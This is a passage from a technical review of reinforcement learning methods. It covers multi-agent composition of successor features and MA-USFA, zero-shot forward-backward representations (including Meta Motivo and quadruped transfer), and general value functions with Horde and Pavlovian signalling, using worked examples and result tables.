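The substitute for alignment is a condition that one agent's gain from switching to an action must not shrink when its teammates switch too. Suppose two couriers each decide whether to use a service corridor. If both use it, they can carry one heavy parcel that needs two robots, but they break one vase. For each feature, the engineer adds the counts when both or neither use the corridor and subtracts the counts when only one does. The result is 1 for parcels and 1 for vases. With weights (1, −0.5), the weighted sum is 0.5, which meets the condition because it isn't negative. With weights (1, −2), the sum is −1, which doesn't.

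This check needs only a dot product, but Zhao and Li's proof covers only teams whose joint value is the sum of separate values for each agent's action. For such a team, the weighted sum is always zero, so the check always passes. The proof doesn't cover the heavy parcel, where a check would be useful.

If no agent affects another's movements or features, stored predictions stay valid whatever the teammates do, but the team is little more than several single agents working side by side. An engineer also has to know that the agents can't interfere with each other. A library recorded while the couriers happened to stay apart wouldn't show whether they could block each other in a corridor.

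### Switching together

Synchronised composition avoids these problems because it only pairs an agent with the teammates assumed in its predictions. The proof is essentially Barreto and colleagues' argument with the whole team treated as one agent. The team can also change policies partway through a task, as the single courier did at its second fork, so it may do better than any stored policy followed from start to finish.

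However, all the agents have to follow the same joint policy at the same time. If the library contains a hurried policy and a careful one, each trained with one set of weights shared by all the agents, the owner can't have one courier be careful near the china while another hurries in the car park. The designer could train a joint policy for each combination of goals, but ten couriers with two possible goals each would require 1,024 policies.

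### A learned way to combine policies

Zhao and Li's own method, multi-agent universal successor feature approximators (MA-USFA), has two layers. In the lower layer, a neural network predicts each agent's successor features from inputs that include a code for the stored policy the agent might follow and a summary of its teammates' weights. The prediction therefore averages over what teammates with those goals tend to do, whereas an ordinary stored prediction assumes one particular set of teammates.

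The upper layer, called the composer, takes the joint state, every agent's weights and all the predicted values as input, and selects a stored policy for each agent. The lower layer is trained first, on tasks with shared goals and tasks with mixed goals, and is then frozen. The composer is trained next. It starts with the same choices as independent composition and learns from the team's rewards when to depart from them. After training, the team can use new weights without further learning.

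Zhao and Li argue that the composer must do at least as well as agents composing independently, because it starts from independent composition and trains only to increase the team's value. Their argument doesn't prove that training achieves this aim.

### Results on a grid and in city traffic

In the first experiment, two agents spend 40 steps on a five-by-five grid, earning rewards for being near resources. When both want to enter the same cell, one of them may be blocked, with a penalty of 2. Zhao and Li vary the probability of a block. In the harder version, both agents value the same region:

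| Probability of a block | Synchronised | Independent | Central controller | MA-USFA | Retrained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 32.6 | 38.4 | 37.6 |
| 0.5 | 31.3 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| 1 | 31.2 | 7.1 | 28.6 | 31.2 | 30.3 |

Independent composition is best when the agents can't block each other, but its performance drops sharply when they can. With five agents and certain blocking, it scores −37, compared with 47 for synchronised composition and 66 for MA-USFA. Synchronised composition is too rigid when the agents value different regions, scoring about 23 with two agents, while independent composition and MA-USFA both score about 38.

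These results are weaker evidence about stale predictions than they seem. Zhao and Li deliberately left the collision penalty out of the features, so the fixed rules couldn't take it into account, while the composer learned from rewards that included it. When blocking is certain, independent composition has a collision rate of 0.369. If that means collisions per step, the penalties over 40 steps come to about 30 points, nearly all of the drop from 38.8 to 7.1.

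Synchronised composition also fails when the feature is missing. When Zhao and Li added a joint policy that sends both agents to the contested spot, the synchronised team chose it and scored 7.1, although the library still contained policies worth 31.2. The guarantee they call unconditional therefore holds only if the features cover everything that affects the reward.

MA-USFA doesn't always match the better fixed rule either. In further runs with the original library and a blocking probability of 0.5, it scored 28.3, against 31.3 for synchronised composition. When blocking was certain, it scored 31.2 whatever the library contained, even when the only stored policy was worth 7.1. A composer that could only choose among stored policies couldn't reach that score, so in practice MA-USFA must also be correcting the choice of actions.

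The second experiment simulates traffic signals at 196 intersections on a Manhattan grid. The features are queue length, waiting time, speed and a measure of traffic pressure. In one task all intersections share the same weights, and in the other each has its own.

| Weights | Method | Return | Completed trips | Mean wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Synchronised | 1,993 | 356 | 12.0 |
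| Shared | Independent | 2,009 | 368 | 10.4 |
| Shared | MA-USFA | 2,165 | 518 | 6.6 |
| Different | Synchronised | 1,527 | 352 | 8.5 |
| Different | Independent | 1,515 | 337 | 8.6 |
| Different | MA-USFA | 1,650 | 483 | 5.5 |

MA-USFA is clearly better here, and a version whose composer trained for half as long did nearly as well on the shared task. But Zhao and Li didn't compare MA-USFA with signals retrained for each task, so only the grid results support their claim that it recovers the performance of retraining. The composer also had 200 episodes of extra training, and the fixed rules had no equivalent.

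The two fixed rules performed about equally, even though traffic from one intersection constantly affects the next. Independent composition can evidently lose its guarantee without performing much worse. The synchronised rule scored 2,032 with one stored policy and 1,993 with five, a decline that its guarantee would rule out if the predictions were exact.

### Earlier uses of separate composition

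Two earlier methods use successor features mainly to help a team explore during training. *UneVEn* (Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) represents the team's value as a sum of one value per agent, so the agents maximise the estimated total when each maximises its own value, though the estimate can still be wrong. In its experiments, eight simulated predators learned to catch prey that at least three had to attack at once, with penalties for attacks by only one or two. The method learned the task at all four penalty levels, while two standard methods failed at the three highest. *Efficient Exploration for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Transferable Successor Features* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2022) learns basic tasks first and uses them to guide exploration in new ones. In both methods, a stale prediction may waste some training, but the agents can learn from the result.

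Zhao and Li's objection applies more strongly to the method in *Knowledge Transfer in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement* (de Almeida, Alegre and Bazzan, 2024), whose agents build a shared set of policies and combine them for new preferences without further training. The method produced effective behaviour in a traffic task that included pedestrians. This result is compatible with Zhao and Li's theorem, because a method can work without a guarantee that it will.

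Zhao and Li also cite *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement* (Nigam, Parikh and colleagues, 2025), which addresses a different problem. Only one agent recombines its policies, and its new teammates follow fixed policies that it has never encountered. Nigam and colleagues state that the stored successor features are no longer valid and that improvement isn't guaranteed.

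Scoring actions by a difference reward gives less weight to what an agent's old teammates contributed. The difference reward is the team's reward minus what the team would have received on average if the agent had acted at random. In one foraging task, the agent had learned to collect red objects with one partner and orange objects with another, and its new partner collected yellow ones. The agent scored 7.64 with difference rewards and 6.63 without them, while the best single stored policy scored 6.24. Without difference rewards, the agent sometimes failed to switch to orange objects after the red ones ran out, because its prediction still included orange objects collected by the old partner.

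When the new partner collected red and orange objects instead, neither stored policy had the skill of collecting yellow ones. The composed policy then scored 5.64, below the best stored policy's 6.24. Zhao and Li's theorem allows this kind of failure, and it occurred here with only one agent recombining policies.

As a remedy, Nigam (2026), in *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams*, proposes making the successor features depend on a code for the teammates' policies, much as MA-USFA's lower layer does. The agent would infer the code by watching its new teammates, whereas MA-USFA needs their weights as input. Watching seems more useful when the teammates come from another organisation or are people.

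### Predictions passed to another agent

The same problem can affect any forecast that one agent gives another. The forecast "three parcels, two vases" may be accurate for the courier that learned it but wrong for one with different teammates. A useful forecast would therefore specify which policy it describes and how the other agents are assumed to behave.

Even up-to-date information may not be enough. Suppose robot 2 had announced that it was going left, and robot 1 had chosen the best reply for itself. Robot 1 would have gone right and earned 149, but the team would have earned only 264, even less than before. Robot 1 would also have needed to know how much its reply would reduce robot 2's earnings.

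Zhao and Li's agents don't send each other messages, so the theorem doesn't show that sharing predictions is harmful. A prediction about something that no teammate can affect stays valid when one agent passes it to another. Other predictions can still be checked by counting parcels and vases, as long as the counts come from trips with the current team.

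## Forward-backward representations trained without rewards

Successor features can only evaluate outcomes using features that a designer chose. Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to remove this dependence. The agent first learns from experience that contains no task rewards, and should then act well on any reward it receives later. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) defines the field strictly, so that the agent may not train further, plan, or do any substantial computation once it receives the reward.

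Forward-backward representations are one of the main methods. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier worked out the mathematics for a single policy in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021), and Touati and Ollivier extended it to a family of policies the same year.

### Counting visits to sets of states

Dayan's table needs a column for every state, which is impossible for a robot with continuous joint angles. The successor measure therefore counts visits to sets of states, such as all the positions inside an office. If s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on are the states that follow action a in state s under a policy π, the measure of a set X is

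M(s, a, X) = Pr(s₁ ∈ X) + γ Pr(s₂ ∈ X) + γ² Pr(s₃ ∈ X) + …

which is the expected discounted number of future visits to X. Some papers also count the present state, or multiply everything by 1 − γ so that the total is 1, but the method works the same way. As with Dayan's table, combining these visits with the rewards gives the value of an action.

The method approximates this measure with two neural networks. The forward map F turns a state and action into a list of d numbers, and the backward map B turns a possible future state s⁺ into another list of d numbers. Their dot product estimates the visits to s⁺ relative to how common s⁺ is in the training data:

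M(s, a, s⁺) ≈ F(s, a) · B(s⁺) × ρ(s⁺)

where ρ(s⁺) is the share of the data that s⁺ makes up. With d = 50, two lists for each of a building's 10,000 positions need only a million numbers, against 100 million for the full table.

The factorisation also makes new rewards easy to handle. Multiplying both sides by the reward r(s⁺) and adding over all states gives

q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a) · z, where z = E[r(s)B(s)]

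and the average runs over states in the data. To encode a new reward, somebody scores a sample of recorded states, multiplies each score by that state's B, and takes the average. For the goal of reaching a particular state, z is simply B of that state.

So far F describes one fixed policy. To cover many policies, F takes z as a further input, and the policy for z chooses the action with the highest score:

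π_z(s) = the action a that maximises F(s, a, z) · z

The same vector z therefore encodes a reward and selects the policy for it. Touati and Ollivier proved that if the factorisation is exact for every z, the policy selected for any bounded reward is optimal for that reward.

### Training the two maps

Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a recorded step from s to s′ by action a, an unrelated recorded state s⁺, and a random z.
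2. Compare F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) with γF(s′, a′, z) · B(s⁺), where a′ is the action that the policy for z would take in s′. Adjust the maps to reduce the square of the difference.
3. Raise F(s, a, z) · B(s′), because s′ really did follow.
4. Adjust a policy network towards actions with a higher F(s, a, z) · z.

Steps 2 and 3 together work like the learning rule for Dayan's table. Step 3 counts the arrival in s′, and step 2 carries over the discounted later visits. With step 2 alone, training could reduce the difference to zero by making the maps predict no visits anywhere.

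Step 3 also solves a problem that Blier and colleagues identify with the obvious alternative, a reward of 1 for reaching an exact target. In a continuous space, the agent would never hit that target, so it would never learn anything. But every action leads to some state, so the agent can learn from each one how to reach that state.

This procedure uses no task reward, but each random z corresponds to an invented reward, so Di Ventura and colleagues call the training "pseudo reward-free". The result is close to successor features. Up to a rescaling, B supplies the features and F supplies their expected sums, but here the agent learns both together, without a designer's list of features.

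### Three rooms by hand

Suppose the courier works in a row of three rooms, with a store on the left, a lobby in the middle and an office on the right. It can move left or right, and stays in place if it hits an end wall. The discount γ is 0.5, and each room makes up a third of the data. Three numbers per list are enough to make the maps exact. Let B be (1, 0, 0) for the store, (0, 1, 0) for the lobby and (0, 0, 1) for the office. F is then three times the expected visits, because the formula divides them by each room's share of the data, which is one third.

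A new owner offers a reward of 1 for each step that ends in the store and 3 for each step that ends in the office. Averaging r(s)B(s) over the three rooms gives z = (1/3, 0, 1). The best policy for this reward is always to head right. If the courier is in the lobby, its options are:

| First move | Visits to store, lobby, office | F | F · z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then always right | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | (3, 1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 |
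| Right, then always right | 0, 0, 2 | (0, 0, 6) | 6 |

The courier goes right. Multiplying the visits by the rewards gives the same scores, 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 for going left and 2 × 3 = 6 for going right.

If the owner swaps the two rewards, z becomes (1, 0, 1/3). The old F would value a move to the left at 3.5, because it predicts that the courier will then turn around and go to the office. The true value is 6 if the courier stays in the store. F needs z as an input so that its predictions change with the policy.

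### A simulated human body

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) used the method to train Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body. They call it a behavioural foundation model, meaning one pretrained agent that can produce many behaviours on request. Thirty times a second, the model reads 358 numbers describing the positions and movements of the body's 24 parts, and sets 69 numbers that control the joints.

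Undirected exploration rarely produces useful movements in such a body, so the researchers added 8,902 motion-capture recordings, about 29 hours of people walking, dancing and doing housework. The recordings show how bodies moved but contain no actions or rewards. Averaging B over a recording's states gives a z for that movement. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the recorded states from those produced by the model's policy for the same z, and the policies receive a bonus when their states resemble the recorded ones. The z values used in training came partly from recordings, partly from states the model had reached, and partly from random draws. Training ran for 30 million simulated steps.

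The researchers tested it on 45 rewards, 50 target poses and 990 recordings that they had kept out of training. For comparison, they trained a separate agent for each reward, pose or recording:

| Test | Separate agents | Model with 25 million parameters | Model with 288 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on the 45 rewards | 249.7 | 151.7 | 179.9 |
| Poses reached | 98% | 48% | 66% |
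| New recordings followed | 94% | 83% | 84% |

The separate agents are clearly better at earning reward and reaching poses. The table somewhat exaggerates their lead over the smaller model, because on those two tests it compares their best of five runs with the smaller model's average over five. The model's advantage is speed. The smaller version took about 12 seconds to score the recorded states, compute z and perform a ten-second episode. A planner that could use the simulator itself took at least 30 minutes per episode and earned an average return of 178.5.

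Fifty people also watched clips of the smaller model and of the separate agents. They judged that both completed the reward tasks about equally often, but found the model more human-like in 83% of these tasks and the separate agents in only 4%. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify how a person walks. The recordings supplied that information, so this result is stronger evidence for the value of the recordings than for that of the forward-backward method. But when Tirinzoni and colleagues stopped using F · z to train the policies, performance fell on rewards and on following recordings, so the method did more than label movements.

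The model performs poorly on movements unlike the recordings, such as those on the ground. It also receives information only about its own body, so it can't find its way around a room or handle objects.

### A physical robot and its data

Four-legged robots have no comparable library of recordings. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) first let a simulated robot explore by following random values of z. Its experience became less varied as training went on, its performance on new rewards fell, and it dragged its feet. Adding a penalty for unnatural movement stopped the dragging but made exploration worse, probably because the safest way to avoid the penalty was to stand still.

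Hu and colleagues kept the penalty but chose exploration goals from states the robot had rarely reached. This produced more varied data and better results on new rewards in simulation. The policies then worked on a real quadruped without further training, which they believe no one had achieved before without outside recordings. An earlier project, BFM-Zero, had put the method on a physical humanoid using motion capture. In both projects, people still decided what good movement looks like, either by choosing recordings or by writing a penalty.

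Plenty of data is not always enough to train a good model. Tirinzoni and colleagues saved all 30 million steps from one of their training runs and trained a new model on them without letting it act. The new model did substantially worse than the original. A policy that can't try out its actions may come to favour ones whose results it has overestimated, and fixed data won't correct those overestimates.

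### Rewards that the encoding blurs

Exact maps may need as many dimensions as there are states. With fewer, different rewards can have the same z. Suppose the three-room courier's lists have only two numbers each, with B equal to (1, 0) for the store and (0, 1) for both the lobby and the office. A reward of 3 in the office and a reward of 3 in the lobby then both give z = (0, 1), so the courier behaves identically for both. The closest fit for going right and staying there is F = (0, 3), which gives a value of 3 for either reward, although the true values are 6 for the office and 0 for the lobby.

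Blier and colleagues found that a factorisation with few dimensions preserves long-range relations between states but loses small-scale ones. A courier using such a factorisation might therefore reach the correct wing of a building but not the correct desk.

Adding dimensions to a forward-backward representation helps only up to a point. Di Ventura and colleagues measured the errors exactly in a four-room grid with 104 positions. Adding dimensions improved the factorisation but made the forward representation F harder to fit, and the total error remained similar to that of successor features.

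Extra dimensions also make a random z less useful for training. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, point out that a body can produce only a limited range of behaviours, so most random directions in a large space have little to do with any of them. They prove that, for random task vectors of length 1, the variance in return between policies shrinks in proportion to 1/d, which leaves the agent with little information about which policy is better. Many implementations use vectors of length √d, which cancels the 1/d, but much of the training with random vectors still goes to tasks where all achievable behaviours score about the same. Taking the vectors from stretches of recorded behaviour instead improved performance on new rewards by 20% on average.

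The formula for z can also pick a poor policy when the family contains a better one. In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) start from the usual z and search nearby values. For each candidate, the trained maps estimate the ratio of how often its policy would visit each recorded situation to how often that situation appears in the data. Weighting the recorded rewards by these ratios gives an estimate of the policy's return without running it. The search also penalises candidates with extreme ratios, because the data provide little evidence about them. The researchers report gains on humanoid control and several other benchmarks. However, because it searches, the method does not meet the strictest definition of zero-shot learning, which allows only a single calculation.

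All these methods assume that somebody can score recorded states in advance. An owner who reacts only to what the courier does can't supply such scores. For this case, *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) proposes that the agent choose a new z at every step, balancing the reward it currently expects against what it would learn from trying something else. The paper tests the idea only on a nine-by-nine grid.

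The usual benchmarks are too narrow to show whether an agent can handle any reward it might be given. Many papers use the DeepMind Control Suite, whose simulated bodies include a two-legged walker, a cheetah and a quadruped, with data from a program that explores without rewards. The test rewards are for behaviours such as standing, running and jumping. Bendib and colleagues' sampling method suits these tests because the tasks are physically plausible and tend to resemble behaviour in the data, but it might help less with more unusual rewards.

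### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

The policy for z always takes the highest-scoring action, so it is normally deterministic. A deterministic policy is enough to maximize any sum of rewards, but not to achieve every goal. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with one state and two actions whose goal is to use both actions equally. The best policy is to choose by coin toss, which the standard method's policies may not include. The owner who allowed one broken vase per trip on average needed a coin toss for a similar reason.

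The soft version of forward-backward representations adds a bonus for randomness during training. The direction of z still encodes a reward, and its length, which runs from 0 to 1, sets how strictly the agent pursues it. A z of length 0 gives a uniformly random policy, and one near 1 gives an almost deterministic policy. If the forward and backward maps are exact, the family of policies contains one arbitrarily close to the best for any objective that is a differentiable function of expected visits. A formula no longer gives the right z, so the agent has to search for it. In the first experiments, it drew 1,024 values of z, estimated the visits each would produce, and chose the one that scored best.

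They tried this in a simple world where the agent picks a point on a plane and stays there. A separately trained model estimated the visits for both methods:

| Objective | Standard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Visit everything evenly | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Reward subject to a constraint | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Robust objective | 0.79 | 0.96 |

The soft version also did better at exploring and at imitating experts' actions with the more complex bodies in the DeepMind Control Suite. The result for constraints is uncertain (±0.52 over three runs). The extension covers only goals about averages, so by itself it doesn't help the cautious owner with the square root, who cares about individual trips.

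The soft version relied heavily on its separate model of visits. When Bagatella and colleagues estimated visits from F and B alone, its score for even exploration fell from 0.90 to 0.49, and its score under a constraint fell to zero. They explain that these estimates are often poor. This makes the representation harder to check. An engineer can still compare F · B with the places a robot actually visits, just as with counts of parcels and vases. But good behaviour is weak evidence that the forecasts are right, because choosing an action requires only that F · z rank the actions correctly. The engineer also can't read "two vases" off any individual entry of z or B, because the entries have no agreed meaning.

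Like successor features, the maps also describe one body in one set of surroundings, so damage to a leg would make them wrong. In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) suggest partly remedying this by searching the values of z for many different behaviours that all do the task well. A damaged robot could then switch to a behaviour that spares the leg. Their searches found varied solutions even in mazes and object-handling tasks where searching directly over network weights almost entirely failed.

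### How much depends on the backward map

Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, asked whether B needs to come from predictions of long-run visits. They trained a network to encode each state as a list of numbers and to predict the encodings of the next five states from that list and the actions taken. A network can do this perfectly by encoding every state as zero. In practice the encodings grew more alike without becoming identical, which reduces the range of rewards they can express. An extra term in the training objective kept them distinct.

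They then froze this network, put it in place of B, and trained F and the policies in the usual way. Averaged over four tasks for each body, the returns were:

| Body | Untrained features | Forward-backward | Next-state prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 198 | 764 | 624 |
| Cheetah | 128 | 377 | 436 |
| Quadruped | 171 | 554 | 613 |
| Point in a maze | 183 | 610 | 671 |

Next-state prediction is ahead on three bodies and behind on one, mostly because of the flipping task, where it scored 493 against 977. With only four runs per method, this is best treated as a tie. Its advantage is clearer when the data cover few situations. It beat every method Jajoo and colleagues compared it with on five of six such tasks. They argue that a standard B learns from policies that may choose actions missing from the data, so errors about those actions spread into the features, whereas next-state prediction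 uses only actions in the data.

The poor scores for untrained features show that the agent needs distinct features that reflect how the world changes, but it doesn't seem to need to learn them jointly with F. F still learned from the successor measure in every column of the table, so the experiment doesn't show that the measure is unnecessary. A method called one-step FB also simplifies learning the successor measure. It learns only which states the data-collecting policy visits, then improves on that policy once for each new reward. Di Ventura and colleagues note that it has performed well, although the resulting policy isn't guaranteed to be optimal.

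## General value functions and signals between agents

Each general value function is a prediction about a named signal, such as the reading of a light sensor or the time left before a collision, whereas the entries of a forward-backward encoding have no agreed meaning. One agent can learn thousands of these functions and can pass a prediction to another agent or a person.

### Predictions about any signal

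An ordinary value function predicts the sum of future rewards. A general value function predicts the sum of any signal that the agent can measure, and three choices define it:

- The cumulant, C, is the signal to add up. It might be a sensor reading, the current drawn by a motor, or simply 1 at every step.
- The policy, π, is the behaviour that the prediction assumes, which may not be what the agent is currently doing.
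- The termination rule, γ(s), gives each state a number from 0 to 1. It works like the discount factor but can vary from state to state, and the sum stops wherever it is 0.

The prediction is then

v(s) = E[ C₁ + γ(s₁)C₂ + γ(s₁)γ(s₂)C₃ + … ]

A general value function is the ordinary value function when its cumulant is reward and γ is constant. Successor features are a set of general value functions, one for each feature, that share a policy and a discount.

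For a countdown to some event, the cumulant is always 1, and γ is 1 until the event happens and 0 when it does. The sum is then the number of steps remaining. The courier robot could predict its arrival at the lift in this way. It learns with the same step-by-step rule as for ordinary values, with C in place of the reward, so the error is

δ = C + γ(s′)v(s′) − v(s)

and it changes v(s) by a fraction α of δ. Suppose the courier predicts that the lift is 6 steps away, takes one step, and now predicts 3. The earlier prediction should have been 1 + 3 = 4, so the error is −2. With α at 0.1, the courier lowers the earlier prediction to 5.8, without waiting to reach the lift.

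### Horde's claim about knowledge

In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) propose that an agent could represent all its knowledge of the world as predictions in the form of general value functions. Logical rules can express a great deal but are hard for robots to learn from sensor data. Differential equations are easier to learn but can't directly express "If I keep moving, I will bump into something within a few seconds". A general value function can express this prediction. The prediction is accurate to the extent that it matches what happens when the robot keeps moving, so the robot can check it without a person's help.

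Horde consists of many independent learners, called demons, that all learn from the same stream of experience. Some predict the results of a given policy, while others learn a policy that maximises a signal of their own. One demon can also use what another has learned. For example, the first might learn what counts as "near an obstacle" from how often random movements soon lead to a bump. The second could then predict whether the robot will be near an obstacle after following a wall to its end.

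*Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (2021) suggests that knowledge may be nothing but prediction. Knowing that your keys are in your pocket would just be predicting that you'll feel them if you reach in. This view fits knowledge of the past less well. If two couriers were in the corridor when a vase broke, the owner may want to know which one broke it, even if every future observation would be the same either way. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) points out that reinforcement learning researchers had called predictions knowledge without working out what conditions a prediction must meet to count as knowledge.

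### Thousands of predictions on one robot

Sutton and colleagues tested Horde on the Critterbot, a wheeled robot. One demon learned to predict how long the robot would take to stop spinning. It adjusted its predictions when the experimenters moved the robot from carpet to a stand that held it in the air, and again when they moved it to a wooden floor.

In another test, the robot spun at random for 100,000 steps while eight demons each learned how to maximise a different sensor reading. All eight learned near-optimal policies. When the robot practised one policy at a time, each took about 25,000 steps, or 200,000 for all eight, so learning in parallel halved the experience needed. The saving should grow with the number of demons, as long as the random behaviour provides enough relevant experience for each one. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that they say little about how a robot would use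 this knowledge.

In *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, Modayil, White and Sutton (2011) tested how many predictions one robot could learn. "Nexting" is a psychologist's word for the way people constantly predict what they are about to sense, such as the next note of a tune. The robot followed the walls of a small pen, passing a lamp on each 40-second lap, and learned 2,160 predictions at once. These covered 53 sensors and 487 of the robot's internal features, each over periods of roughly 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds.

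A laptop updated all the predictions in 55 milliseconds, well within the robot's 100-millisecond time step. Most of the learning took about half an hour. The predictions for the light sensor rose before the robot reached the lamp and fell before it left. By the end of the experiment, their error was close to the lowest possible with the robot's 6,065 features, a minimum that Modayil and colleagues calculated afterwards from the recorded data.

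All 2,160 predictions assumed that the robot would keep following the wall. In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) had a robot move at random and learn what would happen if it kept repeating any one of five actions, such as rotating clockwise. It made a prediction for each combination of action, sensor and timescale, which came to 795 predictions with 53 sensors and three timescales. At each step, the robot updated only the 159 predictions that assumed the action it had just taken.

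To check the predictions, the experimenters interrupted the robot every five seconds or so and made it repeat one action for five seconds. These tests took up half of the 7.3-hour run. On average, the predictions ended up more accurate than the weak baseline of always guessing each signal's mean.

Checking predictions with test drives becomes impractical when there are many policies. White and colleagues therefore developed a running estimate that needs no test drives. It measures how well the predictions satisfy their Bellman equations, as far as the robot's features allow, and they used it while the robot learned about 1,000 policies in real time. The estimate ignores errors caused by poor features, so a prediction can score well and still be badly wrong.

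### Accurate predictions that are no use

A prediction can have less error than another and still be less useful. In *What's a good prediction?*, Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) compare two predictions of a signal that switches between 0 and 1. One rises and falls shortly before the signal does. The other repeats the signal's last value, so it is always late, but its total error is smaller. If the signal indicates a collision, the second prediction is useless as a warning.

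The same problem appeared in a simulated room in Minecraft, where the agent had to predict whether it would touch a wall if it reached out. One version of the prediction used pixels from the agent's view, while the other had only a constant input and could do little more than repeat the latest touch reading. The constant version scored better on a standard running measure of error. But when the agent used each version to learn whether it would touch something after turning left or right, the constant version led to very poor predictions.

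Kearney and colleagues recommend also checking whether a prediction's inputs are relevant to what it predicts, and a constant input is not. Their examples show that a robot can't decide which predictions to keep by comparing errors alone, but they don't refute Horde's account of what makes a prediction true.

### Turning a prediction into a warning

A simple way to use a prediction is to attach a fixed response to it, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal that food was coming. In *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) make the response a message to someone else and call this Pavlovian signalling. The sender learns a general value function, compares its prediction with a fixed threshold, and sends the result as a one-bit token to a receiver, which chooses what to do.

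The Frost Hollow is a row of seven positions. The receiver gains half a point of heat for each step it spends in the middle, and 6 points of heat earn a reward of 1. In the basic version, a cold wind blows for two steps out of every ten. It removes all the receiver's heat unless the receiver is at one of the two ends, which are three steps from the middle.

The receiver needs 12 steps in the middle to earn a reward, but there are only eight steps between gusts, so it has to carry some heat through a gust. It can earn at most one reward for every two gusts, or 50 in an episode of 1,000 steps. For example, it can gather 3 points of heat, shelter from a gust, and then gather 3 more. It collects the reward just before the next gust, so it has no heat to lose when that gust comes.

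The sender observes only whether the wind is blowing. Pilarski and colleagues tried two kinds of prediction:

| Prediction | Cumulant | Termination rule | The token is 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | 1 if the wind is blowing, otherwise 0 | γ is always 0.9 | The prediction is above 2.05 |
| Countdown | Always 1 | γ is 0 if the wind is blowing, otherwise 1 | The prediction is 3 or less |

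A perfect countdown reaches 3 exactly when a receiver in the middle has to leave. A perfect accumulation prediction rises from 1.91 five steps before a gust to 2.13 four steps before, so its token arrives one step earlier than necessary.

### Four ways to keep time

All the steps between gusts look the same to the sender, so it needs some internal record of time. The experiments compare four:

- The bit cascade counts the steps since the last gust.
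- The tile-coded trace also restarts after each gust, but groups later steps into longer and longer intervals.
- The oscillator counts through a fixed cycle and ignores the wind.
- The bias unit is a constant, so it keeps no time at all.

With regular gusts, the bit cascade gave nearly perfect predictions within 500 steps, or about 50 gusts. It also predicted well when the gaps between gusts varied at random or gradually drifted. The oscillator was just as good with regular gusts but useless otherwise, because it lost its alignment with the wind. The tile-coded trace was less precise just before a gust, when several steps fell in the same interval.

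With the bias unit, the predicted countdown rose as the next gust approached, when it should have fallen. The sender stored a single number and kept adding to it until the wind came, which brought it down again.

### What machine receivers learned

The receiver was an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. It observed its position, its heat, the wind and the token, and had to learn from rewards what to do in each combination of these. Nobody programmed it to treat a 1 as a warning.

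The right response to the token depends on the receiver's heat. In the schedule above, a receiver with 3 points of heat should head for shelter when the token turns to 1, but one with 5 points should stay because two more steps will complete the reward. The sender's token means only that a gust is near, so the receiver has to work out whether to stay or head for shelter.

The receiver earned nothing without a sender, but began to earn rewards within 200 to 600 episodes when it had one. *Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making* (Butcher, Brenneis and colleagues, 2022), a shorter account of the same project, reports that the best pairs did about as well as receivers that got their token from an "oracle" with perfect knowledge of the next gust.

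More surprisingly, a bias unit that learned quickly was competitive with the proper clocks. Its prediction was backwards, but it crossed the threshold at fairly regular times after each gust, so the receiver could learn from it. A receiver with a built-in rule to shelter at every 1 could easily have gone wrong with such a token. When the bias unit learned more slowly, however, its countdown was almost worthless, and its accumulation prediction yielded about 30 rewards per episode with regular gusts but almost none with irregular ones.

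A token can also distract the receiver. When a reward needed only 4 points of heat, the receiver could earn one between each gust and the next by staying in the middle, and it learned to do this without a sender. Receivers with the oracle's token did worse, probably because they first had to learn to ignore it.

### A person in virtual reality

The researchers also built the Frost Hollow as a snowy clearing in virtual reality, where a person walked in and out of a sunbeam. The left-hand controller vibrated during a gust, and the right-hand one vibrated when the sender's token was 1. Gusts lasted four seconds and began about 20 seconds apart. Distracting sounds made it harder for the person to count.

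The only participant was a 40-year-old member of the research team, because the pandemic prevented outside recruitment. He completed 90 five-minute trials without being told which sender he had, and the sender started learning from scratch in each trial. Having a sender made no significant difference to his score, but with regular gusts, the wind caught him significantly less often when he had either sender. With random gusts, only the tile-coded trace had this effect.

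He tended to wait for the tile-coded trace's signal but often left before the bit cascade gave one. With regular gusts, the tile-coded trace gave reliable warnings after two gusts, while the bit cascade needed six or seven. The bit cascade has to learn about each short interval separately, whereas what the tile-coded trace learns from one gust can apply to a longer interval. The bit cascade's predictions eventually became more accurate, but too late to be much use in a trial with about 15 gusts.

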